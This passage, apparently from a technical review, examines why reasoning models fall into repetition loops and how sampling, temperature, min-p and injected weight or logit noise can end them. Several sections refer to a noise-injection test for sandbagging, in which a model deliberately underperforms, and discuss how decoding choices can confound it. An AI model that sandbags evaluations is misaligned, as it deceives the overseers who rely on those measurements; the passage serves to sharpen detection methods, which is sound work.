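| I-5, at the first contradiction | 19 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| I-5, in the final loop | 10 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

The teacher was more likely to make progress at every point, as the account based on learning errors predicts. The test was small, though, with two problems, one student and another language model as the judge. It also does not show which of the possible learning errors was responsible. A real reasoning step can be worded in many ways, so Pipis and colleagues could not list the model's possible next steps and compare their probabilities, as they did in the graph.

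The failure at the third cut shows that the text itself can trap a model in a loop it would have avoided on its own. Pipis and colleagues suggest that the teacher may have learning errors too, or that the student's long, confused text may have led the teacher to continue in the same way. In either case, switching to a better model helped more when it happened early.

### Does a larger model loop less?

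Duan and colleagues dispute part of this account. On their set of 700 loop-provoking problems, they found no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation. Their figures look different, however, with separate counts for statement loops (recurring sentences) and numerical loops (recurring digits):

| Model | Statement loops | Numerical loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45% | 17% |
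| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 19% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 6% | 24% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6% | 9% |

Statement loops become rarer as models get larger in both the distilled Qwen and Qwen3 families. Numerical loops become more common in larger Qwen3 models, which hides the trend when the two kinds of loop are counted together. Pipis and colleagues describe mostly statement loops, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. The large gap between R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B also appears in both studies, even though Duan and colleagues used different problems and did not use greedy decoding for these figures.

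R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the last model in the table, counts against any simple rule about distillation. It is a distilled model with only 8 billion parameters, yet it produced far fewer statement loops than the distilled 32B model. How well a distilled model has learned from its teacher may therefore matter more than its size or whether it was distilled. That would fit the learning-error explanation, but nobody has measured those errors directly in these models.

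Other work from 2026 also gives mixed evidence on whether smaller models loop more. *LoopGuard* (2026), which studies loops in very long texts, finds that smaller models collapse into repetition earlier and more often. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* likewise describes small reasoning models as more prone to loops, especially on hard problems, citing earlier work. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), however, the two models most prone to endless loops had 26 and 31 billion parameters. On three prompts chosen because they provoke loops, doubling the token limit from about 4,000 to 8,000 did not resolve the problem. Some of these responses never repeated themselves word for word and were still correcting themselves when they reached the limit. Because of how the prompts were chosen, the result shows that models of this size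 can loop, but not how often they do.

Developers of much larger models also train them to avoid loops. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, describes a short training stage for this purpose. The developers collect the model's own looping responses and find the token where each loop begins. They then train the model to prefer other tokens that it had already ranked as plausible at that point. The method relies on the model's own candidates including a way out when the loop starts, much as the right path in the graph still had a probability of 0.14.

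### Loops that begin in other ways

Duan and colleagues agree that statement loops usually start when the model cannot find a way forward. The text just before a loop often contains attempts at self-correction, such as "I think I cannot solve it. But maybe I can try". They compared 50 looping responses with 50 others and found that words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent shortly before the repetition. The model's attention to earlier uses of these words also rose.

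Duan and colleagues conclude that this shift in attention drives the loop, but the evidence is too weak to establish this, since a model stuck for any other reason would probably also write "Wait" more often. The warning signs are still useful. A simple classifier that uses the model's internal states predicted 64% to 76% of statement loops, depending on the model, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the repetition. It also gave false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses.

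Numerical loops seem to start differently. They are about as common in reasoning models as in base models, which have had no training in reasoning or following instructions. Duan and colleagues trace them to calculations that produce repeated digits, such as the zeros in a long decimal expansion, so the repetition can begin as a correct part of the answer. The digits then fill the recent text, where the model's attention is concentrated, and the model continues them.

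Models can also get stuck when a problem is not difficult. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) found that, among models that reason in several languages, Qwen3.5-4B often wrote very long chains of thought regardless of difficulty, so a long chain does not by itself show that the problem needed one. Its text was especially repetitive on the tasks where it did worst, and a manual check confirmed that many of the chains were loops. Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, trained with the same context length, kept its reasoning short on easier tasks and wrote more on advanced mathematics.

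Chen and Wang found in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) that the form of the output can also matter. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped on none of the prompts that called for ordinary prose but on 21% of those that called for structured text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 7% and 16% respectively. Structured text, such as lists and data records, repeats the same pattern by design, so an extra copy of an entry is an easy continuation even when the task is not difficult.

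Chen and Wang treat how a loop starts and how a model escapes it as separate questions. Under greedy decoding, a model escapes only when another token becomes more probable than the one that continues the loop, whether the loop began with a hard step, a recurring mistake or a row of zeros.

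## How can noise knock a generation out of a loop?

Noise gets a model out of a loop by changing at least one token. If the noise shifts every logit but the same token still has the highest logit, greedy decoding outputs the same token. The chance of a change depends on how far apart the top two logits are, how strong the noise is, and whether the experimenter draws the noise once or again for every token.

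### The gap between the top two logits

Take a step in a loop where the looping token's logit is higher than its closest rival's by Δ. Add to each of the two logits its own random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The difference between two such numbers has a standard deviation of σ√2, so the rival comes out ahead with probability

$$\Pr[\text{rival ahead}] = \bar{\Phi}\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

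where Φ̄(*z*) is the chance that a number from the standard bell curve exceeds *z*. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, use this formula to compare Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with sampling. When the logits are close, noise of strength σ has about the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.83σ. When they are far apart, the noise is much less likely to favour the rival. Its chance shrinks at least as fast as exp(−Δ²/4σ²), while the chance under sampling shrinks only like exp(−Δ/*T*).

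With only two tokens in the vocabulary, these are the chances that the model picks the rival:

| Looping token / rival at *T* = 1 | Gap Δ | Sampling, *T* = 1 | Sampling, *T* = 0.5 | Gaussian noise, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% / 33% | 0.7 | 33% | 20% | 31% |
| 99% / 1% | 4.6 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| 99.9% / 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.00005% |

A real vocabulary contains many rivals, and each of them adds a little to the chance of a change.

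Chen and Wang measured how large the gaps become by repeating sentences up to 200 times and recording the probability *q* of each token that continued the repetition. They used the log-odds, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), which is never larger than the gap to the closest rival. After 200 repetitions, the median log-odds ranged from 6 to 18 across eleven models. Against a single rival, Gaussian noise with σ = 1 closes a gap of 6 about once in 90,000 tries.

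The median token is a poor guide to the whole loop, however, because changing one token can be enough to end it. Some tokens in a sentence stay uncertain much longer than others. Depending on the model, it took 5 to 71 repetitions for half of the sentences to reach a probability of at least 90% at every token. Noise is most likely to end the loop at the tokens that are still uncertain.

### How weight noise reaches the logits

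Weight noise changes the logits indirectly. If σ is small, a first-order expansion gives the result:

$$l_{\theta+\sigma\varepsilon}(x) \approx l_\theta(x) + \sigma J(x)\varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the text so far, and *J*(*x*) is a table with a row for each vocabulary token and a column for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes with that parameter. The random numbers ε stay fixed, but *J*(*x*) changes with the text, so the same noise can raise a token's logit at one point in the text and lower it at another.

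The gap between a looping token *a* and its rival *b* changes by σ(*J*ₐ − *J*_b)ε, where *J*ₐ and *J*_b are the two tokens' rows of *J*. This change is normally distributed with standard deviation σ‖*J*ₐ − *J*_b‖, so the formula for two noisy logits still applies, with this standard deviation in place of σ√2. Weight noise is most likely to change the token where the gap is small or where the two logits respond very differently to changes in the parameters.

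Dufour and colleagues checked the expansion on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The original model first wrote its greedy answers. The researchers then held this text fixed, drew 32 sets of weight noise, and looked at every position where the noise changed the top token. The table shows how often the expansion predicted the same new token:

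| Noise strength σ | Changes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

At 0.001, the strength they used in their experiments, weight noise acts mostly as a shift in the logits. At 0.006, the simple formula fails to predict three out of four changes. Tice and colleagues test for sandbagging with noise up to 0.01. Models differ in their sensitivity to noise, but much of that range is probably too strong for the expansion to describe.

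The same problem may arise in loops. Dufour and colleagues did not select looping texts, and the gaps in an established loop are usually larger than in ordinary text. Closing larger gaps takes stronger noise, which makes the expansion less reliable. The check also used fixed text, so it does not cover what happens after a changed token becomes part of the input.

The effect also depends on which weights receive the noise. Dufour and colleagues note that noise in the weights that determine which tokens an attention head attends to passes through a softmax, which can weaken it. According to their formula, the weakening is greatest when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one earlier token. If copying heads do this in a loop, small noise in these weights would hardly change which token they attend to. This is an inference from the formula, since they did not study loops.

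### Sampling is fresh noise followed by a greedy choice

Ordinary temperature sampling is itself a form of logit noise. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve that produces large positive numbers more often than a bell curve does. At each step, draw a new Gumbel number *g*(*v*) for every vocabulary token, multiply it by *T*, add it to the token's logit and take the highest total. The chance that token *k* comes out on top is

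$$\Pr\left[\arg\max_v \big(l(v) + T g(v)\big) = k\right] = \frac{\exp(l(k)/T)}{\sum_{u \in V}\exp(l(u)/T)}$$

which is exactly the softmax probability at temperature *T*. Dividing every total by *T* doesn't change which is highest, so adding plain Gumbel noise to the scaled logits *l*(*v*)/*T* gives the same result.

To see why, we can write each Gumbel number as −ln *E*, where *E* is a random waiting time from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The token with the highest *l*(*v*)/*T* − ln *E*(*v*) is then the one with the lowest *E*(*v*) × exp(−*l*(*v*)/*T*). Each of these products is also an exponential waiting time, for an event that happens at a rate of exp(*l*(*v*)/*T*). The chance that a given token's event happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

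Dufour and colleagues prove that adding Gumbel noise to the logits is equivalent to sampling for whole responses, as long as the noise is new at every step. It therefore breaks loops exactly as often as sampling does. Fresh Gaussian noise is not quite equivalent, and should break fewer loops with large gaps than sampling at the matching temperature.

### The chance of leaving in one cycle

Suppose a loop is 20 tokens long, and at each step the model can choose either the token that continues the loop or one alternative. If the looping token always has a probability of 99% at temperature *T* = 1, the chance of repeating the whole passage is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the model leaves the loop within one cycle about 18% of the time. At *T* = 0.5, the odds of 99 to 1 become 99² to 1, and the chance of leaving within one cycle falls to 0.2%.

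For loops in general, Chen and Wang multiply the chances of all the tokens that would continue the repetition. If the text already contains *k* copies of a passage of *L* tokens, then

$$\Pr[\text{at least } m \text{ more copies}] = \prod_{j=k}^{k+m-1} Q_j, \qquad Q_j = \prod_{l=1}^{L} q_{j,l}$$

where $q_{j,l}$ is the chance of picking the passage's *l*-th token after *j* complete copies. With constant probabilities, the 20-token loop behaves as follows. The last column uses 1,500 cycles because that many fit into 30,000 tokens, the limit that Pipis and colleagues set for reasoning models.

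| Looping token at *T* = 1 | Temperature | Leaves within one cycle | Average further copies | Still looping after 1,500 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 18% | 4.5 | almost never |
| 99% | 0.5 | 0.2% | 490 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 2% | 50 | almost never |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 0.002% | 50,000 | 97% |

Xu and colleagues found that each repetition tends to make the next one more likely, so the chance of leaving a loop is not constant in practice. A loop can therefore last forever even if the model could choose a different token at every step. Chen and Wang show that a loop has a positive chance of lasting forever exactly when the chances of leaving at each cycle add up to a finite number. For example, if the chance of leaving started at 18% and halved with every cycle, about two thirds of loops would never end.

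The chance of leaving a loop varied widely between models. After 200 repetitions, the median chance of leaving within one more repetition at *T* = 1 was about 10% for Llama-3.2-3B and about 0.016%, or one in 6,300, for Qwen3-8B. Because the researchers supplied the repeated sentences, these figures measure how firmly a model continues a loop, not how often it would enter one.

If a model has only a very small chance of escaping a loop, it may reach its token limit before it does. Chen and Wang had models write structured text, such as lists and tables, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At *T* = 0.6, without excluding any tokens, 53 of 360 responses from Qwen3-4B looped until the limit, as did 40 of 360 from Llama-3.1-8B. At *T* = 1, the numbers fell to 24 and 0.

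Top-p sampling can make it impossible to leave a loop. If *p* is 0.95 and the looping token has a probability of 99%, the sampler can pick only that token, so the chance of leaving is zero rather than 18%. Chen and Wang prove that, for any *p* above one half, this happens exactly when the looping token's probability reaches *p*. With *p* = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of their repeated passages, depending on the model, had no chance of leaving the loop during the last ten repetitions.

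Noise added before the software excludes tokens can push the looping token's probability below *p*, which lets the model sample other tokens again. Weight noise and activation noise always act before this step, and logit noise does if the experimenter adds it before the exclusion.

### Noise drawn once gives no new chance at each cycle

So far the noise has been redrawn at every token. If the experimenter draws it once and reuses it, a model that fails to leave the loop on one attempt tends to fail on the next. Dufour and colleagues illustrate this with two tokens, A and B, that compete twice. Suppose A's logit is 0.4 higher than B's both times, and the noise is Gumbel noise of strength 1. With fresh noise, A comes out ahead 60% of the time at each step, and therefore both times in 36% of cases. With fixed noise, the second result always matches the first, so A comes out ahead both times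 in 60% of cases.

In a loop, the model chooses among the same tokens in every cycle. If the first token in the example is the one that continues the loop, the model is still in the loop after ten rounds only 0.6% of the time under fresh noise, compared with 60% under fixed noise.

The difference is larger for the 20-token loop. If each looping token has a probability of 99%, the noise is Gaussian with σ = 1, and all the tokens and their alternatives are different, the model has a 1.2% chance of leaving the loop in the first cycle. With fresh noise, the chance of leaving within 100 cycles is 69%. With fixed noise, it remains 1.2%, because a draw that doesn't break the loop in the first cycle won't break it later.

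Fixed noise can still end the loop if the experimenter draws it many times. With 100 separate draws, there is again a 69% chance that at least one works. Tice and colleagues' test gives noise repeated chances like this by trying about 500 noised copies of the model. But a benchmark contains many problems, and a copy's score rises noticeably only if it finishes several that the original did not, without losing as many elsewhere.

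Before a loop has formed, fixed noise may work almost as well as fresh noise. Dufour and colleagues prove that the two have the same effect as long as each step is a choice between tokens that have not competed before. The result is exact only for an idealised model that considers a few candidates at a time, but it suggests that fixed logit noise is better at preventing a loop than at ending one, because many of the close choices early in a response are new, while a loop repeats earlier choices.

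Weight noise differs from fixed logit noise because *J*(*x*) changes with the text. The change it makes to the logits is not exactly the same in every cycle, so in principle a noised copy of the model could leave a loop after several repetitions. But nothing random happens between cycles. Once the model has repeated the same text many times, the recent text looks nearly the same in each cycle, so the change in the logits probably varies little. A noised copy that falls into a new loop is then about as stuck as the original model was in the old one.

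### Activation noise can leave traces

If the experimenter redraws activation noise at every step, the noise gives the model new chances to leave the loop in each cycle, as sampling does. It can also affect later steps without changing a token. For every token, each layer of a transformer stores sets of numbers called keys and values, which attention heads use to look back at earlier text. This store is called the KV cache.

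If noise disturbs the internal state at one layer, the layers above it compute their keys and values from the disturbed state, and these stay in the cache for the rest of the response. Two copies of a passage can then have identical text but slightly different keys and values.

Noise that leaves traces in the cache might weaken a loop, because induction heads rely on matching the current text with earlier copies. It might also have little effect, since small random differences could average out over many copies. The outcome probably depends on the layer and the strength of the noise. Noise added after the last attention layer leaves no trace in the cache, so it can affect later steps only by changing a token, as logit noise does. The traces also disappear if the software recomputes the cache without noise.

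The words that noise changes may matter more than its direct effect on the hidden states. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports experiments that added noise to the hidden states of models that pass each state through the same layers several times. "Looped" refers to this design, not to repeated text. Small noise hardly altered the passes through the layers, but the answers still changed because a different token early on led to different text later. In the LoopUS model, most answers were already broken at a noise strength of 2, but the internal states clearly separated from those of the undisturbed model only at 8.

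If a small disturbance changes a token, the model can go on to produce a different answer, unless the repeated text already in the context leads it back into the loop.

### Leaving a loop is not the same as solving the problem

Experiments on noise can measure three different things: whether a model avoids loops, whether it leaves a loop it has entered, and whether it then reaches the correct answer. If the noise is present from the first token, a drop in loops may only mean that the model entered fewer of them. To test whether noise helps a model leave a loop, the experimenter has to add it after the loop has begun.

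A model can leave one loop and enter another, as OpenThinker3-1.5B did on the AIME problem about pairs of letters. Chen and Wang saw a similar shift when they used DRY, which lowers the logits of tokens that would extend a repeated passage. DRY is weak in passages that contain many line breaks, colons or quotation marks. In four sets of responses, it eliminated the loops with long stretches between these characters, but the number of loops with at most five tokens between them rose from 70 to 83. Chen and Wang explain that some responses moved from the first kind of loop to the second.

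A model that stops looping may still choose the wrong next step. When Pipis and colleagues sampled from the model that had not learned which of the graph's five long paths led to the goal, it went back to the start much less often, but its accuracy rose only to about 20%, the rate expected from choosing at random. None of the training walks included a wrong path, so the model had also learned to take the same path again after each return.

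Sampling worked far better when the training walks tried different paths, raising accuracy from 44% to about 99%. The model visited its most frequent path only about twice. Randomness was enough here because the model already gave the correct path a reasonable probability and could continue after a failure.

Results from real models are also mixed, and fewer loops did not always mean more complete responses. When Chen and Wang switched Llama-3.1-8B from its default settings to plain sampling at *T* = 1, the number of structured responses that looped until the limit fell from 54 to 0, but the average share of requested items that the model produced also fell, from 66% to 47%. With Qwen3-4B, the same change reduced such loops from 59 to 24 and raised the share of items from 34% to 40%.

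Very strong randomness also makes nonsensical tokens more likely. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a story by Llama-3.1-8B. At *T* = 1, the four most likely next tokens together had 90% of the probability. At *T* = 2, it took 51,845 tokens to reach the same share. The example of a loop with a single alternative per token leaves out these many unlikely tokens.

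In one test, Roush and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter model to fix reported software problems. It solved 33% to 37% of them at *T* = 1, depending on the sampling method. At *T* = 2, it solved none with top-p or top-k, because its commands became garbled within a few turns. Noise strong enough to end almost any loop may therefore also prevent the model from finishing its answer.

### Experiments inside a running loop

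No published study appears to have added random noise to a model's weights or internal states during a loop and counted how many responses escaped. The closest evidence is the control condition in Hiraoka and Inui's work, where switching off random neurons stopped far fewer loops than switching off repetition neurons, which is a reason to doubt that an untargeted disturbance works well after a loop has begun. But setting neurons to zero differs from adding noise, and weight noise affects the whole model rather than a selected set of neurons.

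Other researchers have made targeted changes. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* compares a model's behavior in text that ends 50 tokens before a loop starts with its behavior in text that begins 50 tokens after the start. The method removes one component of the model at a time to find layers where this strongly changes the probability of the next looping token. The loops came from sampling at *T* = 0.7, so this much randomness had not prevented them. According to the study, a response without a detected loop may still be incomplete or wrong.

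According to Chen and Wang, the method in *LoopGuard* removes the repeated end of the text from the KV cache. Noise leaves those copies in place. The method doesn't use random noise, so it doesn't show how well noise would work.

The evidence is better for fresh logit noise. Chen and Wang's formula applies to any method that draws new randomness at each step and depends only on the earlier text and its logits. Sampling at *T* = 1 is exactly the same as adding fresh Gumbel noise of strength 1, so Chen and Wang's measured chances of leaving, from about 10% to 0.016% per repetition after 200 copies, are results for one kind of noise in an established loop.

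They do not apply to fixed noise, where the result in one cycle affects the next, or to activation noise, which can change the cache while the text stays the same. For weight noise, the formula would apply to each noised copy separately, but someone would first have to measure the logits of those copies in a loop.

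## Does ordinary random sampling already do the same job?

Ordinary random sampling mostly does the same job of ending loops. Raising the temperature makes loops rare in most of the reasoning models that researchers have tested, and developers recommend it for this reason. Accuracy sometimes rises with temperature, sometimes falls and often hardly changes. Some common sampling settings can keep a model in a loop, and some remedies that add no randomness end loops more reliably than sampling does.

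### How sampling methods developed

Greedy decoding keeps only one version of the text, so it has no other version to explore when a repetition begins (*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, 2025). Beam search keeps several partial responses at each step and returns the most probable one, but this does not solve the problem because repetitive text can be highly probable. Holtzman and colleagues showed with GPT-2 that beam search and low temperatures tend to produce generic, repetitive text.

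Sampling from the whole vocabulary has a different drawback. Each of the least likely tokens has a tiny probability, but there are tens of thousands of them, so a long response will probably include a few that make no sense. Later methods still sample at random but limit which tokens can be chosen.

Top-k sampling, which Fan and colleagues used in 2018, always keeps the same number of tokens, whether one token has almost all the probability or hundreds are reasonable options. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, which keeps fewer tokens when a few of them have most of the probability. Both methods rescale the probabilities of the remaining tokens to add up to 1, then sample from those tokens.

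At high temperatures, top-p can still let in many unlikely tokens. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p sampling as a remedy. The software finds the probability of the most likely token, $p_{\max}$, and multiplies it by a fixed number, $p_{\text{base}}$, usually 0.05 or 0.1. It keeps only the tokens that reach this threshold,

$$V_{\min} = \{v \in V : p(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}\}$$

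and then rescales and samples as before.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sentence that describes a rainbow as the result of the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. These are the probabilities of the four most likely next words, first without any exclusion and then at temperature 3 with top-p or min-p:

| Setting | "light" | "sunlight" | "water" | "sunshine" |
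|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 1, no exclusion | 98.3% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *T* = 3, no exclusion | 34.4% | 8.1% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| *T* = 3, top-p | 38.2% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| *T* = 3, min-p | 80.9% | 19.1% | excluded | excluded |

With $p_{\text{base}}$ = 0.1, the threshold at temperature 3 is 3.44%, so "water" falls just below it. Top-p keeps these four words and many less likely ones.

### How a sampler can keep a model in a loop

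Suppose these words were the candidates at one step of a loop, and "light" continued the loop. At temperature 1, top-p with *p* = 0.95 would keep only "light". Min-p with a base of 0.1 would do the same, because any other word would need a probability of at least 9.8% to be kept. Lowering the base to 0.01 would keep "sunlight" too, giving the model a 1.3% chance of leaving the loop. Top-k with *k* = 20 always keeps 19 other candidates, so on its own it never makes leaving impossible.

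Chen and Wang prove that min-p removes every alternative to the looping token exactly when that token is more than 1/$p_{\text{base}}$ times as likely as the next most likely one. With a base of 0.1, this held for every token throughout the last ten repetitions in 85% to 100% of their repeated passages, depending on the model. Developers often combine top-k with top-p, and top-p can then remove the alternatives that top-k has kept.

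Raising the temperature does not always bring back alternatives to the looping token. By default, llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, excludes tokens before it applies the temperature. If only one token is left, it has a probability of 100% at every temperature. The Transformers library applies the temperature first, so a higher temperature can bring alternatives back and a lower one can remove them. At *T* = 0.7, for example, top-p with *p* = 0.9 leaves no alternative once the model gives the looping token a probability of 82.3%, instead of the 90% needed at *T* = 1. Two experimenters who use the same model, temperature and *p* can therefore get different loop rates if their software applies these steps in a different order.

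### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claim that min-p improves both the quality and the variety of generated text, especially at high temperatures. They ran their main tests on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, was as follows:

| Temperature | GSM8K, no exclusion | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p |
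|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6% | 36.1% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 27.7% | 30.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0.7% | 18.4% | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 24.6% |

Min-p limits the damage above temperature 1, but these results do not show that a high temperature with min-p is better than a low one. The best GSM8K score in the table comes from top-p at temperature 0.7, and min-p's GPQA scores are all close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

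Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, dispute the claim in more detail. They ran GSM8K on models from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p. To compare the methods fairly, they drew equal numbers of settings at random for each, from 1 to 100, and compared the best scores. Min-p did no better than the others. When they repeated the test with a different prompt format, min-p did better than the others for 2 of 12 models.

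Schaeffer and colleagues also reanalysed the human ratings of the generated text. The original analysis left out the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the total. In the high-diversity setting, min-p significantly beat another method in only one of twelve comparisons after a correction for multiple tests. Nguyen and colleagues then ran a new human study. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p had an advantage in that study only at temperatures where it was rated lower than at some other settings.

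Nguyen and colleagues defend their comparison at fixed temperatures because users often choose a temperature in advance. They also agree that min-p and top-p perform about equally at temperatures between 0 and 0.5. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to compare the methods at a fixed temperature or by their highest scores at any temperature. Min-p seems to help at a temperature of 1.5, but the evidence that it improves the highest score is weak.

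The same issue arises when an evaluator takes the best score from hundreds of noised copies. A fair comparison would give ordinary sampling as many attempts, with different temperatures and random seeds, and take the best score.

### What happened between temperature 0 and 1

Pipis and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether raising the temperature reduces looping. On AIME, they raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, kept each model's default top-k and top-p settings and used no repetition penalty. Loops became less frequent as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher temperatures. The results on GPQA Diamond at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 showed the same overall pattern.

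Pipis and colleagues report that raising the temperature can also substantially improve accuracy in many reasoning models. But the smaller models wrote longer responses than the larger ones. For example, OpenThinker3-1.5B and 7B used many more tokens than their teacher, QwQ-32B, even at temperatures where hardly any responses looped.

Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap mainly because of the extra length. Randomness lets the model take an option other than its first choice, but it does not correct the learning errors that made the wrong choice likely. Their experiments with graphs show how large this problem can be. In one version of the task with five long paths, the training walks took the correct path from the junction 50% of the time, took one of the wrong paths 20% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time.

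At temperature 0, the trained model's accuracy was close to zero. At temperature 1 it reached about 72%, but its walks averaged 67.4 in length, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The perfect learner would also have reached the goal almost every time within the same limit. As in the earlier worked example, a student that cannot tell the five paths apart gives the correct one a probability of 14%, so it needs about seven visits to the junction on average to take the correct path, while the perfect learner needs two.

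Temperature was a good remedy where the learning errors were small. In the task whose training walks chose every path equally often, the trained model's average length at temperature 1 was 29.6, almost the same as the perfect learner's 29.9.

Randomness also hurts performance when a model has no loop to escape. On the easier graph, which had shorter paths, greedy decoding already worked almost perfectly. Raising the temperature made the walks longer because the model sometimes went back to the start by chance. On the harder graph, very high temperatures also made the model follow connections that did not exist.

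### Temperature and benchmark scores

Randomness can get a model out of a loop, but it can also replace a correct token with a wrong one. Whether a score rises depends on how often each happens, so a model that loops a lot should gain more than one that rarely does.

*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) provides the clearest example. It tested models after compressing their weights to about 2 bits each. When Qwen3-32B went from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.6, the share of responses with loops fell from 28.8% to 18.0%. The share that reached the token limit fell from 26.2% to 13.2%, and the average length fell from about 10,200 to 7,300 tokens. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.0%.

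The same change did not improve the smaller Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy stayed at 16% to 17%, and nearly all its responses looped or reached the token limit at both temperatures. Compression had apparently damaged this model too badly for choosing different tokens to help.

The 2026 study *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* tested six models on engineering tasks at temperatures from 0 to 1 and also found that the effect of temperature depends on the model. Two Gemma 4 models hardly reacted to it. The other models got worse as the temperature rose when they answered without reasoning, but gpt-oss:20b, a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model, improved when it reasoned at length. This fits the idea that randomness can help models more when they write out long chains of thought, although the improvement may not have come from fewer loops.

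Other studies found almost no effect. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), four open models with 31 to 120 billion parameters answered 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge at temperatures of 0 and 1. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model, and no change was statistically significant. More random sampling is unlikely to help a model produce a fact it does not know.

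*Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy on mathematical problems of 31.4% at temperature 0, 32.1% at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 29.5% at 1. Each figure comes from 156 runs, so the increase is one more correct answer than at temperature 0, and the drop at temperature 1 is three fewer. Differences this small could easily be chance, although the paper interprets the increase as a sign that some exploration helps.

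An average score can also hide changes in which problems a model solves. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that generating more responses at one temperature eventually stops helping and leaves some problems unsolved. Models solved different hard problems at different temperatures, but could solve the easy ones at any temperature. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) likewise argues for mixing temperatures when a model makes several attempts, and cites earlier work in which simply spreading the attempts evenly over a range of temperatures helped.

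These results make a single success under weight noise hard to interpret. A noised copy may solve a problem that the original model fails at temperature 0, but the original might also have solved it at 0.4 or 0.8. Before crediting the noise, an experimenter would have to try several temperatures on the original model.

### What developers recommend

Most developers of reasoning models advise users to set the temperature high enough to avoid loops, according to Pipis and colleagues, who give the model pages of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as examples. Chen and Wang list the developers' recommended settings for the models in their study. The recommended temperature is 0.6 for Qwen, Llama, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-4-mini. Top-p is 0.9 for Llama and 0.95 for the other three, and Qwen also has a top-k of 20.

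Some newer models run at higher temperatures. According to the study of engineering tasks, reasoning models usually default to around 1, and the Gemma 4 developers recommend even higher values for creative tasks. Higher temperatures also serve other aims, such as more varied writing, so a high default alone does not mean that a model is prone to loops.

Models can still loop at the recommended settings. On prompts that asked for reasoning, lists and structured text, Chen and Wang found loops in 15.6% of responses from Qwen3-4B and 4.5% of those from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger and newer model. The models' default settings include top-p, so some of them may have been unable to leave a loop once the looping tokens became likely enough.

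Greedy decoding therefore runs many reasoning models in a way their developers advise against. If weight noise raises an honest model's score under greedy decoding, the first check is whether sampling at the recommended temperature raises it just as much. If it does, the noise probably made up for an unsuitable decoding method, and there is no need to suppose the model was hiding anything.

### Penalties for repeated text

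A more direct remedy is to lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. The most common version is the repetition penalty, which Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, studied in detail. If *z* is the logit of a token that is already in the text, the software replaces it with

$$z' = \begin{cases} z/\theta & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ z\theta & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

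where θ is usually between 1.1 and 1.3. Both operations make the token less likely.

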